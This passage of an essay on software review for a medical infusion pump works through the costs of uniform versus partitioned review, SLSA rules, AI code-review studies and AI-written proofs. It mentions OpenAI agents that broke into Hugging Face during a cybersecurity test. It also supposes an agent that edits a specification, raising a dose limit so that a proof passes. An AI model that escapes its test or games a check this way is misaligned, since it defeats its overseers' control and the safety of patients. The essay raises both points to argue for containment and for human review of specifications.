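Suppose uniform review takes 1,000 hours per change because the engineers re-verify all six applications. Under separate review, they re-verify only what the change-impact analysis identifies, which takes 200 hours on average. But they must first spend 6,000 hours building the partitions, writing the contracts and showing that the applications keep to them.

After n changes, uniform review has taken 1,000n hours and separate review 6,000 + 200n. After seven changes, uniform review has taken 7,000 hours and separate review 7,400. Separate review takes less total time from the eighth change on, when it has taken 7,600 hours and uniform review 8,000.

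This assumes that nobody ever gives a privileged change the light review. Now suppose that each such mistake does harm equivalent to 100,000 hours of work on average, that the light review prevents none of it, and that uniform review would have caught half of the cases. If m is the share of changes that engineers misclassify, separate review adds an expected loss of

`m × 0.5 × 100,000 = 50,000m hours per change`

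Reviewing every component alike saves 800 hours per change, so it is worthwhile only when 50,000m is less than 800, or when m is below 1.6 per cent.

The next table changes one input at a time. The middle column excludes misclassification, and the last column excludes the cost of establishing separation, which the owners cannot recover.

| Input changed | Separate review pays from | Highest tolerable share of misclassified changes |
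|---|---|---|
| None | 8th change | 1.6% |
| Establishing separation costs 12,000 hours | 16th change | 1.6% |
| Separate review averages 600 hours | 16th change | 0.8% |
| Uniform review costs 300 hours | 61st change | 0.2% |
| A mistake costs 1,000,000 hours | 8th change | 0.16% |
| Uniform review catches 90% of the mistakes | 8th change | 0.9% |
| Uniform review catches 10% of the mistakes | 8th change | 8% |

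Owners who have not yet built the partitions should also count the 6,000 hours. If they expect 20 changes over the pump's life, this adds 300 hours to each change and reduces the saving to 500 hours, so they can tolerate misclassifying only 1 per cent of changes. With ten changes, the limit is 0.4 per cent.

Uniform review would catch a larger share of some kinds of fault than of others. It would almost certainly have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's content file, but probably not the xz backdoor.

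Owners can estimate m by having an independent engineer reclassify a random sample of past changes. By the formula used earlier for AI monitors, finding no mistakes in 186 changes would show with 95 per cent confidence that m is below 1.6 per cent. If a mistake does ten times as much harm, the sample has to be 1,871 changes, which is more than most pumps will ever have. A good classification record alone therefore can't justify separate review when the possible harm is that large. The owners would also need partitions that limit the harm a misclassified component can do.

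### Conditions that favour uniform review

**Small systems.** If engineers can review a whole product in 100 hours, separate review can't save more than 100 hours per change, so it would take more than 60 changes to recover an investment of 6,000 hours. A small product takes less work to partition, but it still needs a kernel, a schedule and evidence for both. The Dutch helicopter team considered developing everything to level A because the less critical components were fairly small.

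If machines do most of the checking, a uniform policy may cost little more than a selective one. Random testing of the finished system is especially cheap for a large program because, as the MIT computer scientists Jackson and Kang point out in *Separation of Concerns for Dependable Software Design*, its cost does not depend on the amount of code. To show with 99 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in R uses, testers need about 5R tests without a failure, or 5,000 tests for one failure in 1,000 uses. For one failure in a billion hours, the rate often demanded in aviation, they need 5 billion hours, which is more than half a million years. They must also start the count again after any repair, because a repair creates a new program. Random testing is therefore a good uniform check only where owners can accept a modest failure rate.

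Reviewing every component alike is the better choice when a program has no real partitioning between them. Engineers can leave a component out of a review only if showing that it is irrelevant takes less work than verifying it. In a program written in C, any module can overwrite another's data. Jackson and Kang conclude that a claim to a smaller trusted base is less useful in such a program, because the argument for it takes about as much work as the analysis it was meant to avoid.

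Separate review saves less time when changes often alter the architecture. If a local change to the pump takes 100 hours to re-verify and an architectural one takes the full 1,000, an average of 200 hours means that about one change in nine is architectural. If half of the changes are architectural, the average rises to 550 hours, separate review saves time overall only from the 14th change, and the tolerable share of misclassified changes falls to 0.9 per cent. Even at the 200-hour average, a team that has to rebuild its partitions after every seventh change never recovers the hours spent building them, because seven changes save only 5,600 hours. New products often change this way, so their owners may do better to review everything alike until the design is stable.

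### A small trusted base for each requirement

Jackson and Kang reply that the amount of code relevant to a requirement depends on the design. Designers can arrange a system so that each critical requirement has a small trusted base, which is Lampson's trusted computing base applied to a single requirement.

Their argument works even if every line of the program is critical to something. Suppose there are k requirements, each with its own trusted base of size B, and the bases don't overlap. Jackson and Kang guess that the cost of analysing code grows with the square of its size, because the analyst has to consider how its parts interact. Analysing each requirement against its own base then costs kB² in total. Without the division, the analyst has to examine the whole program, of size kB, for every requirement:

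`k × (kB)² = k³B²`

With k requirements, the division reduces the effort of analysis by a factor of k². For three requirements with 2,000 lines each, that is a factor of nine. If effort grows only in proportion to size, the factor is three.

Separate review saves more when most of the code has no critical task. Jackson and Kang suggest that perhaps 5 per cent or less of an online bookshop's code affects whether card numbers stay secret, so a design that isolates this code might cut the cost of checking that they do by a factor of 20. Both numbers are guesses, and their paper includes no measurements of a real system.

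Programmers often make this harder by representing each customer as one object that holds all of that customer's data, including a reference to the credit card. The shopping cart refers back to the customer, so code that only handles carts can also reach the card, and an analyst has to examine it too. Jackson and Kang would make billing a separate service. Other services would give it a customer number and an amount, and only the billing service could look up the card.

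Kang and Jackson's *Patterns for Building Dependable Systems with Trusted Bases* describes two designs that produce a small trusted base. A trusted kernel uses a small core of the system to protect a set of resources. An end-to-end check tests correctness at the system's end points. For example, if the pump and the hospital's server both calculate a fingerprint of the treatment record and compare the results, nobody has to trust the network programs in between to leave the record unaltered.

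Jackson and Kang acknowledge that their formula overstates the saving when one analysis can serve several requirements. For instance, a reliable communication channel needs to be verified only once. They expect this sharing to matter most in devices where nearly every function is critical. They suggest the infusion pump may be one, because it is hard to imagine a fault in it that wouldn't compromise safety.

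In the six-application pump, perhaps only the log and the upload program could fail without affecting treatment, so reviewing non-critical code lightly would save little. Most of the 800 hours saved per change would have to come from contracts that keep old evidence valid. Separate review would probably save less for a pump than for a bookshop.

### A minimum for every change

Owners can combine the two policies by requiring a minimum level of review for every change and adding stricter checks for privileged components. SLSA, a framework for protecting software against tampering, offers one possible minimum in its *Source* requirements. At level 4, the highest, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch, which is a line of development the organisation has chosen to control. The author can be one of the two, but if the author alters the change during the review, the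 reviewer must also approve the final version.

SLSA's two-person rule does not depend on what a component does, so a logging library gets the same review as a login server. But SLSA requires a readable display of changes only for plain text. It recommends one for other files, so reviewers could still approve unreadable test data like the files that hid the xz backdoor. An organisation may also exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates libraries automatically. A robot that can change the source on its own is privileged, so its own code needs strict review.

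Level 3 requires the organisation to enforce its own rules on the branches it names, so the owners can add stricter checks there. The pump's makers could keep dose control in a separate repository and accept changes to it only after a timing analysis and a full set of hardware tests.

A minimum can be worth its price even if it catches few faults. Suppose it adds 50 hours to each separately reviewed change and catches a fifth of the harmful mistakes. Separate review now saves 750 hours per change instead of 800, but uniform review would catch only another 30 per cent of the mistakes:

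`750 / (0.3 × 100,000) = 2.5 per cent`

The owners can now tolerate misclassifying 2.5 per cent of changes instead of 1.6, although separate review becomes worthwhile only from the ninth change, one later than before. This assumes that uniform review would catch everything the minimum catches.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also chose a mixed policy. It is raising baseline protection across all its research infrastructure and adding further restrictions for high-risk work.

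### Testing the property after every change

OpenAI also concluded from the incident that an organisation can't establish a security guarantee once and then rely on it. Gaps open through human error, changes to systems that don't seem relevant to security, and "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks".

The company therefore recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break the properties that matter most, for example, that no high-risk run can reach the internet. The agents try any route, including shared services and configuration. If they succeed, the organisation learns of the gap, whichever changes opened it.

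A simple program is enough to check some properties. The pump's makers could run one every night that bypasses the display and sends a test pump's dose control a rate outside the drug library's limits. When a programmer deleted dose control's own check as a duplicate, this test would have revealed the loss the next night.

This kind of testing makes separate review safer because it doesn't depend on anyone having classified the change correctly. But someone has to write down the property being tested first, and passing the test shows only that this attacker failed this time. The testing agents are also a hazard and need strict containment, since OpenAI's incident began with agents undergoing a cybersecurity test. The recommendation rests on one company's analysis of its own incident, but the reasoning applies to any system that changes often.

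### AI produces more changes than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

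| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Before the surge, nine in ten changes that received a written comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first code. That time rose to a peak near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The study measured load and delay but did not count how many changes were waiting.

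The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed yet. The results also may not carry over to a maker of medical devices, because the company sells customer-support software and its developers chose when to start using AI.

Even so, they show a weakness of uniform review that the pump calculation leaves out. When reviewers can't keep up, they may still approve every change but examine fewer of them closely. Much of the code then gets only a light review, without its owners having decided which parts are safe to review that way. A company in this position would also not meet SLSA's level 4 on its protected branches, because an AI reviewer doesn't count as one of the two trusted people.

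Separate review also recovers its setup time sooner when development is faster. If the pump's team makes ten changes a year, it reaches the eighth change, where separation breaks even, after almost ten months. At 3.1 times that rate, it gets there after about three months. Uniform review would then take 31,000 hours a year instead of 10,000, while separate review would take 6,200 once the partitions exist. The saving is smaller if many of the extra changes move the partition boundaries.

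### How many faults AI reviewers miss

AI may make it affordable to give every component a minimum level of review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,000 past changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, from 98 open-source projects. They counted a bug as found if it appeared among an agent's five most serious comments. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 per cent of the bugs for about $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7 per cent.

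The researchers chose half of the bugs because human reviewers had spotted them before the change was accepted. The best agent found 79.6 per cent of these, but only 64.2 per cent of the other half, which the reviewers had missed. Together, people and the agent found 82.1 per cent of all the bugs. The human share of that figure is a poor measure of human skill, because it depends on how the bugs were chosen.

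Agents performed up to 25.5 per cent worse on two large private codebases. The private code could not have been in the models' training data, and only 22.8 per cent of its bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 per cent in the open-source projects. An agent's odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times higher when the bug was visible in those lines. Yang and colleagues also found that agents missed more bugs in large changes and seldom ran the code. AI review is therefore weakest when a change breaks a component somewhere else, and those faults matter most for this choice.

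*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower detection rate. The best systems it tested found about a third of 174 known defects. A commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1 per cent, although 78 per cent of its comments were useful. The study used older models in simpler set-ups, and all its defects came from changes that projects had already accepted. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.4 per cent on bugs of that sort, so the two studies agree more closely there than in their headline figures.

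Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers and not decide alone which changes to accept. The newer results support the same conclusion for privileged components, because even the best agent failed to find more than a third of the bugs that people had missed. Neither study reports how often agents raise false alarms on changes without bugs, which would determine how much of the reviewers' time an AI minimum takes.

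### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs is a safer task to give an AI model, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects any wrong step. If the model succeeds on half the proofs, people only have to finish the rest.

Success rates vary with the model and the task. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a small model, which an organisation could run on its own computers, proved 51.67 per cent of the theorems it attempted from seL4, the verified kernel. An earlier project proved 27.06 per cent of a different sample. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) covers systems software written in Rust. On 460 tasks whose original proofs relied on smaller supporting results, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate dropped only from 92 to 87 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's dropped from 71 to 57 per cent.

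The models still fail to prove some theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes an seL4 theorem that a model kept failing to prove, even after several rounds of error messages from the checker. But general coding agents are replacing specialised systems. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that earlier automatic provers for Coq, another proof checker, had proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted. It claims better results from giving whole theorems to Claude Code, a general coding agent.

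These percentages measure the share of theorems proved, not the hours of work saved. A model that proves half of the theorems may save much less than half of the work if the remaining theorems are the hardest. For example, seL4's reply capabilities once required a person-year of work.

Reducing the work needed for proofs helps both policies. If it cuts the pump's preparation from 6,000 hours to 2,000, separate review saves time overall from the third change onward. If it instead cuts a uniform review from 1,000 hours to 300 and the other figures stay the same, separate review saves time only from the 61st change. The second reduction would require proofs, or at least precise specifications, for all six applications, and few products have them.

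The checker also accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. If dose control can exceed the specified maximum of 100, an AI agent with permission to edit the specification can make the proof succeed by raising the maximum to 1,000. The specification is therefore privileged, and a person who understands the pump has to review every change to it.
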